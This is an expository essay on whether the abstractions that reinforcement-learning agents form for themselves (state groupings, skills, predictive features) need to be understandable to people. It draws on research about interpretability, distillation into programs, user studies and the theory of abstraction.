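# Must the abstractions that learning agents form for themselves be understandable to people?

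## What is an abstraction in a learning agent, and what does an expert's label do?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. A numerical reward measures its success, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. An agent that treats every detail of every situation as new learns very slowly, so practical agents rely on abstractions, which are compressed descriptions used in place of the full detail. Examples are "next to a wall" and "go through the door". For a long time human experts chose and named these descriptions. Agents can now form their own, and people may have no word for some of them. Whether that matters depends on what an abstraction is and what the expert contributed.

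### A robot in a room

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, describes an imaginary robot with a round base, two wheels, a camera and a finger. At each time step it takes one of five actions: roll forward, roll backward, rotate 30 degrees left, rotate 30 degrees right, or extend the finger, which retracts by itself. A sensor at the fingertip reads 1 if the finger touched something during the step and 0 if it did not. The robot moves among walls, rooms and doorways but starts with no knowledge of them. Ring also scrambles the order of the camera's pixels, so that the agent has no hint that their values form a picture.

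Ring gives his robot no errand, so suppose that a charging dock stands in one corner and that the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching it and 0 on every other step. The full situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands and which way it faces, is the state. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

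$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that reaches the dock on its fifth step earns a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and one that takes twenty steps earns about 0.14. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. Many learning methods estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that lead to states with higher values.

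The robot has access only to its sensor readings, which contain much less information than the state. When its back is to a wall, for example, its camera shows open floor, and the current image doesn't reveal the wall.

### States, skills and predictions

Compression helps an agent because the resources needed to learn about an environment and plan within it grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hiker who wants to get back to a campsite across a river. The hiker thinks "I am west of the river, so I should cross it", and does not plan the angle of each leg.

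"West of the river" is a state abstraction, a function that groups different states so that the agent treats them alike. Suppose the robot's room has 1,000 distinguishable positions with twelve headings at each, which makes 12,000 states. A function $\phi(s)$ that equals 1 when a wall is within reach of the finger, and 0 otherwise, reduces them to two groups. Whether a state abstraction is good depends on what the agent uses it for. This one is enough for deciding whether to extend the finger, but it is useless for finding the dock, because it puts the dock's corner in the same group as every other stretch of wall.

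Crossing the river is a different kind of abstraction because it compresses a course of action. It is usually formalised as an option, also called a skill. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states where the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. Ring's robot has an option he calls "rotate to touch", which may start anywhere. Its policy uses only the two rotations and the finger, because every other action carries a prohibitive penalty. It always stops when the agent predicts that its finger would meet something, and otherwise stops with probability 0.1 on each step. Because of that 0.1 chance, a slow policy often stops before the robot finds the wall, so training favours the shortest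 turn. From six rotations away, even the best policy reaches the wall only about 53 percent of the time ($0.9^6$).

That option depends on a prediction, and predictions are the third kind of abstraction. An ordinary value function predicts future reward. A general value function (GVF) predicts the discounted future sum of any signal that the agent can sense, given a way of behaving:

$$v_{\pi,\gamma,C}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_{t+j}\right) C_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

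The signal $C$, called the cumulant, takes the place of reward. If $C$ is the reward, the formula reduces to the ordinary value function. Everyday examples of cumulants from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in the image. The discount has a time index because it can vary with the situation. If it is constant, the product is $\gamma^k$.

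Ring's simplest prediction, which he names Touch, fits this form. The cumulant is the fingertip sensor, the policy is to extend the finger, and the discount is 0, because the matter is over after one step. Every term of the sum except the first then vanishes:

$$v_{\text{touch}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[C_{t+1} \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = \text{extend finger}\right]$$

Since the sensor reads either 0 or 1, this is the probability that the robot would feel something if it put its finger out now. A prediction with a longer horizon can indicate distance, measured in the robot's own steps. For example, a robot with a bumper could predict collisions under a policy of rolling forward, with a discount of 0.9 that drops to 0 when the bumper registers a collision. The prediction would be 0.73 for a wall that the robot would hit on the fourth step, and 0.39 for one that it would hit on the tenth.

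The agent learns such predictions by comparing its current estimate with what it senses next and its next estimate, so nobody has to supply the right answers. It can then make predictions about other predictions. TouchLeft estimates what the Touch prediction would be after the robot rotates 30 degrees to the left. Twelve such predictions, arranged around the robot like the numbers on a clock, let it keep track of a wall behind it. Touch Adjacent estimates what the Touch prediction will be when "rotate to touch" ends, which is in effect whether anything is near enough to feel. An agent that chooses actions based only on whether Touch Adjacent exceeds one half is using a state abstraction, so the three kinds of abstraction overlap more than their definitions suggest.

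Ring carries the construction through twelve layers, up to rooms and floor plans. He does this on paper and assumes a perfect learning mechanism, so his argument is much more about what predictions could express than about whether an agent would ever learn these particular ones.

### What the expert contributes

Here, an expert label is a human decision about what an abstraction is to represent, what to call it, or both. It differs from the labels that people attach to training data. Kearney (2023) argues in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* that training labels are limiting because an agent that learns the concept of a cat from annotated pictures can learn nothing more about cats once the annotations run out. The touch prediction doesn't need people to annotate data, since the fingertip supplies the labels, but somebody, or something, must still decide that touch is the thing to predict.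 An expert who does so specifies what the agent learns, names the result, and sets a standard for judging it. People tend to do all three at once by saying "touch", but removing them one at a time would show what depends on each.

In specifying a prediction, the expert decides that contact is worth predicting, that extending the finger is the relevant behaviour, and that one step is far enough ahead. Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, observe that a human designer typically makes such choices. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, describe bionic limbs and industrial laser welding, where engineers specified by hand both the predictions and how the system would use them. Ring also picks all his forecasts himself, and he says that how an agent could pick them is an open question.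 Without an expert's specification the robot can still learn, but it has infinitely many candidates and no reason to start with touch. It might predict the brightness of a single pixel after two left turns. The agent needs something to replace the expert's prior knowledge that solid things stop robots, and Kearney, Günther and colleagues use the agent's error on its main task.

The robot does not use the name, however. Ring writes out each prediction both as a formal definition and in ordinary words, and only the definition enters the computation. If the prediction were called "forecast 1", the robot would behave exactly as before, but people would find its behavior harder to understand. An engineer can keep a dozen numbered forecasts in mind, but Horde, an existing architecture for learning GVFs, has trained thousands at once. Without descriptive names, somebody who wants to know why the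 robot stopped short of a doorway would have to work out what each relevant forecast is about.

People may be able to understand a prediction without a name for it. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, hold that the cumulant, policy and discount of a GVF are inherently interpretable, even though they give no intuitive explanation in natural language. This seems right for the touch prediction, since anyone who reads "fingertip sensor, extend finger, one step" can supply the word. It is less convincing when the cumulant is a weighted mixture of several hundred scrambled pixels, or is itself a prediction about a prediction some ten layers up. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski also distinguish knowing what a prediction is about from knowing why it has the value it has. The second is hard whenever the agent computes its estimate with a complicated non-linear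 function, even if the prediction has a good name.

Names can also mislead. Ring warns that people are tempted to read a forecast called "steps to wall" as an objective distance, when it predicts only what this agent would experience if it walked. Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue in *Making Meaning* that a GVF blends all the agent's experience of a given situation into one expectation, so by itself it cannot identify the wall that the robot has just bumped into as the same wall it hit ten steps ago. A person who hears "wall" assumes a lasting object, so removing the word prevents a false inference, though it also makes the forecast less convenient for people to use.

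The least visible job of an expert's label is to help a designer judge the prediction. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) intend "touch" to express whether the agent can touch a wall, without the agent having to try. A predictor that repeats the sensor's last reading can have a low error, because the reading stays the same on most steps. But it registers a wall only after the finger has met one, which is too late for a robot that is supposed to avoid collisions. A designer who knows what the prediction is for can see this fault by looking at when the estimate rises. The usual error measure cannot be relied on to show it, and in their Minecraft test it favoured the useless predictor.

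If nobody has said what a prediction is for, the agent can still check its accuracy by putting out its finger and comparing the result with its estimate. But there is no basis for choosing between predictors that both have low error. We could choose the one that most improves the agent's decisions, which requires no human vocabulary, but that is a different standard. For example, a prediction might earn reward because the wall beside the dock happens to be darker than the others, and a designer who had asked for "touch" would call that a failure.

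These jobs can be done separately. A designer can specify a cumulant without naming it. An agent can also choose a cumulant that a person describes later, which researchers call post-hoc interpretation. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the policy sees only a list of named concepts, so the expert does all three jobs in advance.

### Three readings of "must"

An abstraction is interpretable if a person can correctly predict or explain what it does from its parts. The claim that learned abstractions *must* be interpretable can mean three different things, which are tested in turn in the following sections.

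The claim that a learning agent's abstractions must be understandable to people can mean that the agent will perform worse if they are not. Names don't affect the agent's computation, and Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability as a benefit "of a different character" from the ones that speed up learning. But experts provide knowledge as well as names. Klissarov and colleagues also report that skills defined by a human expert can greatly ease an agent's exploration and learning, and that a structure that fits the environment badly can make both worse. How often the abstractions that people understand are also the ones that help is an empirical question.

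The claim can also be about the designers, who have to judge the agent's abstractions and repair them. If the robot keeps ramming a door frame, an engineer who traces this to the touch prediction can check the camera features that the prediction uses and retrain it. If the fault lies in a forecast whose cumulant nobody can describe, the engineer may know only that the reward has fallen. But designers have the code, the training records and the patience to study them, so statistics about the learning process might be enough for them, though not for a customer.

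The remaining claim is about other people who oversee the agent, work beside it, or hope to learn from what it has found. In Klissarov and colleagues' example of a navigating robot, an observer can follow or object to "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", but can do very little with a list of forces at the joints. The work on prosthetic arms that Kearney, Günther and Pilarski review suggests that people do not always need words to understand what a machine is doing. Participants repeatedly said that they did not trust a limb whose internal predictions they could not see, and they worked with it better once they saw those predictions in raw form. In another experiment, users positioned a robotic third arm more precisely when they felt the machine's forecast of motor torque as a vibration on the arm. Engineers had decided what such systems would predict, so the users still benefited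 from an expert's specification, even when the prediction reached them as a vibration.

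## What does it mean for an agent that builds its own policy to be interpretable?

A person can understand a policy by reading it or by having it explained. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) use "interpretability" for policies that people can read, and "explainability" for anything done afterwards to clarify a policy that they can't. A short list of if-then rules is interpretable in this sense. A heat map of the pixels that most affect a neural network's output and a paragraph of text from a second model are both explanations.

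An explanation of an agent's policy can be false. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model learns to act and another learns to explain the first model's strategy in words. The second model trains on explanations from human players, so it learns to produce similar ones, but nothing in the training requires them to match the agent's actual reasons.

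The same model can serve as a policy or as an explanation of one. Suppose engineers train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to copy a neural network. If the tree then controls the robot, anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy. If the network stays in control, the tree is only an explanation, and its value depends on how closely it matches the network. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) made such copies of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their tree chose the same action as the original in 78% of states, and their logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, did so in 73%. When the copies controlled the lander, the tree earned 45.6% of the original's return and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. The logistic regression performed so differently from the original that it is a poor explanation of the original's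 behavior, even though it earned a higher return.

Even for a policy that people read directly, "interpretable" has several meanings. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A learning procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand it well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution. Simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the amount of calculation needed for one decision. For example, a balanced tree with about a thousand tests takes a long time to read but uses only about ten of those tests to reach a decision.

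Lipton was writing about models that learn from labelled examples. Glanois and colleagues apply his terms to reinforcement learning and conclude that they are not very informative about a whole agent, since few practical agents are simple in every part. They recommend asking about each component separately. An agent that builds its own policy has at least five things to ask about: its input features, its state groups, its skills, the rule that chooses among the skills, and the process that produced them all.

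### One layer at a time

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which looks for a charging dock in the corner of a room, has learned a network that turns its scrambled pixels into a few dozen features. It has also learned a state group that people would call "wall within reach" and two skills that they would call "go to a wall" and "follow the wall". Its top-level rule is to follow the wall if one is within reach and otherwise to go to one, which works because the dock is in a corner.

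Anybody can simulate that rule and predict that a robot in the middle of the floor will head for a wall. But they can't predict from the rule which wall it will choose or what it will do at an open doorway. That depends on the network that runs "follow the wall", which may have tens of thousands of weights, and on exactly when the robot stops counting a wall as within reach. For a state group, the natural test is whether a person can predict which group the agent will put a new situation in. If the agent has actually grouped views whose lower half is dark, people who think of the group as "wall within reach" will predict correctly in this room but may not in another.

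Skills can be partly readable. A person may understand an option's stopping condition ("when a wall is within reach") without understanding the movements that lead up to it. This is often enough for planning. An agent can reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for how it works, much as a programmer calls a library function, and Klissarov and colleagues regard this as one of the main attractions of hierarchy. But the hidden part may be what causes a failure. In one of their examples, a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A person reading a log of the robot's skills would see "open the door" but could not tell from it why the door stayed shut.

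Their overview accordingly describes interpretable behaviour as a benefit of some hierarchical methods but not others. A hierarchy guarantees only a shorter description of what the agent is doing. If the agent found its skills by a statistical criterion, that description may read "skill 3, skill 11, skill 3". The top layer can also be opaque. If engineers write the skills by hand and a network chooses among them, an observer will always know what the robot is doing, but not why it is doing it at that moment.

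The process that creates an agent's abstractions may be easy to state even when the abstractions are not. An agent that follows the rule "keep a prediction if it reduces the error on the main task" may end up with predictions that nobody can describe. Understanding a procedure well enough to guarantee its results is harder than stating it, and Lipton denies that modern deep learning meets that standard. Understanding the procedure matters more for an agent that keeps learning than for a finished model, because each update can change the other layers. An engineer who works out what a feature responds to may have to do it again after later updates.

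Qian and colleagues provide a real example of a readable layer on top of an opaque one. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network compresses four screen images (28,224 numbers) into 16 features, and a decision tree uses those to choose the action. In one worked example, the tree selects action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. Each step is easy to follow, but nobody knows what the features stand for, so a reader can't tell whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost or towards a pellet. When the team asked a language model for a plain-English version, it could only restate the same comparisons in a sentence.

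On the spacecraft task, the inputs are physical quantities. In the example there, the vertical velocity is −0.58, below two successive thresholds, and the craft is hardly rotating, so the tree fires the main engine. People can read that as "falling fast, so brake". The two trees have the same form and, as printed, the same depth. In Lipton's terms both are simulatable, but only the lander's is decomposable. (Even the simulatability is partly a matter of presentation, since Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels and report scores for the full ones.)

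### Measuring with a machine in place of a reader

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure interpretability by counting something instead. The most systematic attempt is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took neural networks that other researchers had trained and distilled them, which means training simpler policies to imitate them. In the method that worked best on the simpler control tasks and the simulated robots, the simple policy acts, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the simple policy reaches. The researchers add these examples to a growing set and refit the simple policy to it. This works better than copying from the network's own runs, probably because the simple policy also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

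They did this for 15 kinds of policy: linear formulas, small neural networks of four sizes, ordinary decision trees of five sizes, and "oblique" trees of five sizes, whose tests can combine several inputs. This produced about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for classic control problems and the rest for simulated robots and Atari games. To compare them, they "unfolded" policies into plain Python programs with every operation written out in sequence. They then measured how long a program takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of simulating a decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Without the unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had.

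One of the unfolded programs drives a car whose engine is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{don't push:}\quad & -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

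Near the bottom of the valley, $p$ is about −0.5. If the car is rolling right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the program pushes left. The program therefore pushes the car in the direction it is already moving until it has enough speed to get out.

In the printed program, however, position and velocity appear as "s[0]" and "s[1]". A reader who didn't know which was which could do all the arithmetic correctly and never discover the swing. Both proxies would give the program the same score if the variables were named, because they measure simulatability and don't measure whether the parts mean anything.

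Whether trees or neural networks scored as more interpretable depended on the proxy. Trees did better on time per decision, but on size, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their method, because earlier user studies favoured trees and Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. But this may be weak support, since the method was unlikely to fail a test that it could pass by agreeing with either source on each measure.

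 A stricter test would compare the scores of individual policies with how well people read those same policies.

The trade-off between simplicity and performance varied by task. On the spacecraft task, simpler policies did as well as complex ones up to a point, and the best compromise was a small neural network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. In Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers, none of the simple policies succeeded. When the team predicted interpretability scores from properties of the task, the number of inputs accounted for about 81% of the predictive importance for decision time and 36% for size.

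That last result is a reason to be careful with agents that form their own abstractions. The easiest way to shorten a rule is to give it fewer inputs, and a learned feature network does this. If we measure only what comes after the network, such as a tree over 16 unnamed features, the policy looks simple because its complexity has moved into the network. Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem by using versions of Atari games that supply the positions of objects instead of pixels, so people had already decided what the objects were.

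### What people manage to do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in explainable reinforcement learning often consult no users, and that those who do tend to ask how confident or well informed people feel. They want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, in which 29 participants predict an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them.

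The closest human counterpart to the proxies comes from classifiers, which make single decisions and do not act over time. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand, and then to say what the answer would be if one input changed slightly, without redoing the sums. Guessing would give 50% on either task. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had tried:

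| Model | Worked out the answer | Predicted the effect of a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People could run the neural networks better than chance, but they predicted the effects of changes no better than chance, so following a calculation had not taught them how it behaves. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation, a measure much like Kohler and colleagues' decision time. People took longer on calculations with more operations for every kind of model, but their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. The other two kinds of model had a narrow range of counts, which may explain why they showed no clear trend.

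The length of the rules did not significantly predict people's accuracy in a task closer to supervising agents. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people rules for a team in a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were in a formal logic that can express conditions such as "always avoid this square" and "eventually reach that one". Participants chose among three answers to judge whether any plan that obeyed the rules would win, and were right 45% of the time on average. How deeply the rules were nested did not significantly predict accuracy either, and it made no significant difference whether people saw a raw formula, English text or a decision tree. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, so length may still matter outside that range, but the study shows that most readers can misjudge rules even when they are short, have precise meanings and appear in English.

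Participants also tended to err toward approval. They did well on valid rules but were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, which supports Gyevnar and Towers' distrust of self-reports.

People can sometimes diagnose an agent without reading its policy. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that finds video clips of an agent that match queries such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4". They gave a simulated driving agent a fault that made it start trying to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight could query for clips, while the other five watched a fixed selection of important moments.

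Both groups first proposed a trigger after seeing two clips of the fault, and then investigated. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 in the group that could query and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the other. Four of the eight people who could query identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who couldn't. These numbers are weak evidence because the groups were tiny and started from different levels. The recordings of how people worked are more convincing. Six of the eight who could query revised their first idea, and they usually tested an idea by requesting clips that could refute it, which the other group could not do.

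The students chose their queries from drop-down menus of terms that a domain expert had selected, including "Lane 2" and "above." If the fault had depended on a group of states that the agent had formed for itself, and no combination of the expert's terms matched that group, the students could have watched the crashes but could not have asked what triggered them.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

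Glanois and colleagues mostly take the system designer's point of view, and note that an end-user or a legislator may need something completely different. An engineer who wants to repair the docking robot has to find the faulty layer, so decomposability matters more to her than a short program. She can also run experiments to find out what activates a feature, so she can work with one called "number 13".

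An operator who works beside the robot has no time to simulate its policy. Some of Slack and colleagues' participants needed more than half an hour to simulate one small network. The operator can use a correct forecast of the next few seconds, such as "it will follow this wall as far as the corner", without knowing the weights behind it. A named skill with a reliable stopping condition is useful to him even if its policy is opaque, provided somebody has checked that the name is accurate.

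A regulator has to judge situations that haven't happened yet, and must be able to refuse approval. The tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues found would be worst here, since a regulator's job is to catch rules that permit disaster. Lipton, discussing European proposals for a right to explanation, suggests that a useful explanation must contain claims that could turn out false and give people a way to contest the decision if they do. "It stopped because a wall was within reach" meets the first condition, because anyone can look for the wall. Checking "It stopped because feature 13 exceeded 0.81" requires access to the network, and someone who confirmed it would still not know whether stopping was reasonable.

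The reader of a policy can also be another machine. Formal verification software searches a given range of states for any in which the policy would take a forbidden action. If there are none, it proves that. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and found that the time needed to prove a policy safe on these questions rose steeply with the size of the network. Small policies therefore suit verification software as well as people, but the software doesn't need the policy's abstractions to have names.

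But a person has to write the question that the verifier checks. Kohler and colleagues give the example of whether a lander close to the ground could ever fire its engine in a way that pushes it downwards. An engineer can write this question because height is one of the policy's inputs. If the inputs were 16 features that the agent had made for itself, the verifier would run just as well, but nobody would know which feature values meant "close to the ground".

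## Does the theory of useful abstraction require human meaning?

Researchers who study abstraction mathematically ask how much return an agent loses when it treats different states as the same. This loss depends on the rewards, on where each action leads, and on how heavily the agent discounts the future, but not on whether a person could describe the groups. The theory gives a clear account of the best an agent could do with an abstraction, but much less information about how quickly the agent would reach that level.

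### How much a grouping can cost

The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider groupings in which any two states in the same group have nearly the same optimal action values:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \max_a |Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon$$

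Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent finds the best policy for the grouped problem and then follows it in the original one. Abel and colleagues proved that its loss, from any starting state, is at most

$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps, shown here with a discount of 0.9 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Grouping shifts the action values by up to 0.1 at each step, and the discounted errors add up to at most $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. The agent may therefore overrate a poor action by 1 and underrate the best one by 1, so it can lose 2 in value from a single choice. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

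But an agent that receives at most 1 per step cannot earn a return above $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so a guarantee that it will lose at most 20 is worthless. At this discount, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In two of Abel and colleagues' test problems, the agent kept all or nearly all of its return as they loosened the condition and the number of groups fell. In a third, where a taxi had to deliver passengers, the return held up at first and then dropped sharply, apparently because grouping had begun to remove information that the taxi needed to finish the job.

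The same condition can produce groups that people understand or groups that they don't. One test problem is a grid of ten rows and four columns with rewards only at the top. All the states in a row have the same optimal action values, so the agent can replace the 40 states with ten groups without losing any return. Anybody would call these groups "rows". Another problem has 100 states, and each action leads to one of two states picked at random. Grouping still reduces the number of states there, though the agent loses some return, and the only description of each group is that its members have similar prospects.

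Abel and colleagues made these groupings by solving each problem first. Their experiments therefore show that good groupings exist, but not whether an agent could find them before learning the task.

### Renaming the groups

Names make no difference to the value of an abstraction. Suppose the abstraction $\phi$ gives each state a code from 1 to $k$, and the policy is a table $g$ with one action for each code. In state $s$, the agent takes the action $g(\phi(s))$.

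1. Shuffle the codes with any permutation $\sigma$, so that each state's new code is $\phi'(s) = \sigma(\phi(s))$.
2. Rearrange the table to match, so that $g'(c) = g(\sigma^{-1}(c))$.
3. In any state, the agent's action is now $g'(\phi'(s)) = g(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(\phi(s)))) = g(\phi(s))$, exactly as before.
4. Since the agent acts identically in every state, it has the same chance of every sequence of events, and therefore the same expected return.

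With ten groups, there are 3,628,800 equally good ways to assign the codes. The agent gains nothing if one of them matches the names an expert would have chosen.

However, the argument is only about the codes, not about how states are grouped. People may understand the group "wall within reach" from the states in it, whatever its code is, and the argument doesn't show that such groups are no better than others. It also assumes that the agent uses a code only to look up an action. A neural network that receives the codes as ordinary numbers will tend to treat groups 3 and 4 alike, so shuffling the codes could change how fast it learns, though the best policy would still be just as good.

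### Two readable concepts of unequal value

The theory would favour understandable groups if they were always useful, but Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) give a small counterexample in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a loop. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and it earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing for other steps. It may know only one fact about its state, either whether the number is even or whether it is divisible by 3. The two facts are equally easy to understand.

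Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. If it knows whether its state's number is even, it can stay in odd states and step right from even ones. Staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. States 2 and 4 are one step away, so they are worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

If the agent knows only whether the number is divisible by 3, it can recognise state 3 and stay there, but it must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep stepping in one direction, say right. State 2 is then worth 9. From state 1 the agent collects 1 and moves to state 2, which gives $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. From state 4 it collects nothing and moves to state 1, which gives $0.9 \times 9.1 = 8.19$.

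| Starting state | Reward there | Value if the agent knows "even" | Value if the agent knows "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

These averages match the 9.5 and 9.1 that Raman and colleagues report. The second concept does worse because the agent leaves state 1, where it could have stayed and collected a reward at every step.

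The condition on action values identifies the better concept. States 1 and 3 have identical optimal action values, and so do states 2 and 4, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 for "even" and the bound on the loss is also 0. For "divisible by 3", the largest gap within a group is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. The bound is then 380, far above the largest actual loss of 0.9, but it still ranks the two abstractions correctly.

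Raman and colleagues use the same condition to select concepts automatically from a list that people can read. They treat a set of concepts as another way of grouping states, so they use Abel and colleagues' formula unchanged as their guarantee for named concepts.

### Symbols that follow from skills

Planners traditionally reason with symbols that a designer writes down, such as "the door is open". Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out which symbols an agent needs to tell whether a plan made of its own skills will succeed.

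Suppose a plan for the docking robot is to run "go to a wall" and then "follow the wall", and that the robot may start anywhere in a set of states $Z$. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of states where the two skills may start, and let $Z_1$ be the set of states where the first skill may leave the robot. The robot can be certain of completing the plan exactly when

$$Z \subseteq I_1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2$$

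A longer plan requires the same check at every step. Konidaris and colleagues proved that an agent can therefore judge any plan if it can represent where each skill may start and work out where each may end. Both abilities are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions. The paper defines a symbol as a name for a set of states and for a test of whether the current state belongs to it. The robot runs the test, and the name can be any label.

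Some skills end in the same small set of states wherever they begin. An agent with such skills can draw a graph with an arrow from one skill to another whenever the first always ends where the second can start. It can then discard the tests and plan by following the arrows. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez had already concluded in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that nobody needs to design the symbols in advance, and that an agent could in principle learn its own.

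The symbols in their examples are nevertheless easy to understand. In one example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock, first in a small grid, then in a large one, and then in the physical world. If it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key, and using it, four yes-or-no facts are enough in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. In an experiment, a physical robot had to tell whether it could pick up a bottle inside a cupboard. For this it needed a symbol that people can recognise as "the cupboard door is open", which it learned from its own sensor readings.

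This is probably because people had chosen the skills. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, stresses that an agent's skills determine its representation, and that new skills require a new representation. Suppose the docking robot had taught itself a way of following walls that works within half a metre of a wall unless the light comes from the left. Its planner would need a symbol for exactly that set of states. If a person simplified the symbol to "near a wall", some of the robot's plans would fail.

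### Models that need not depict the world

Many agents plan with a learned model that predicts the reward and the next state. People naturally judge such a model by how faithfully it depicts the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge it by what a planner does with it. The planner holds an estimate $v$ of how good each state is, and uses the model to update that estimate for a policy $\pi$:

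$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy picks and $S'$ is the state the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and estimates if they always produce the same updates.

In the four-state loop, for example, a model could wrongly predict that stepping right from state 1 leads to state 4 instead of state 2. The mistake is harmless because states 2 and 4 have the same value. A planner that starts with every value estimate at zero and repeatedly updates the estimates for the best action will still reach the correct values using this model. But if the designers later moved the reward to state 2 alone, the same model would mislead the agent.

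Grimm and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the policies and estimates a model must support become more varied, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model is left. An agent with many different tasks therefore has less freedom to misdescribe its environment. Its model may still be unreadable, because even a perfectly accurate model can be written in a code that nobody understands.

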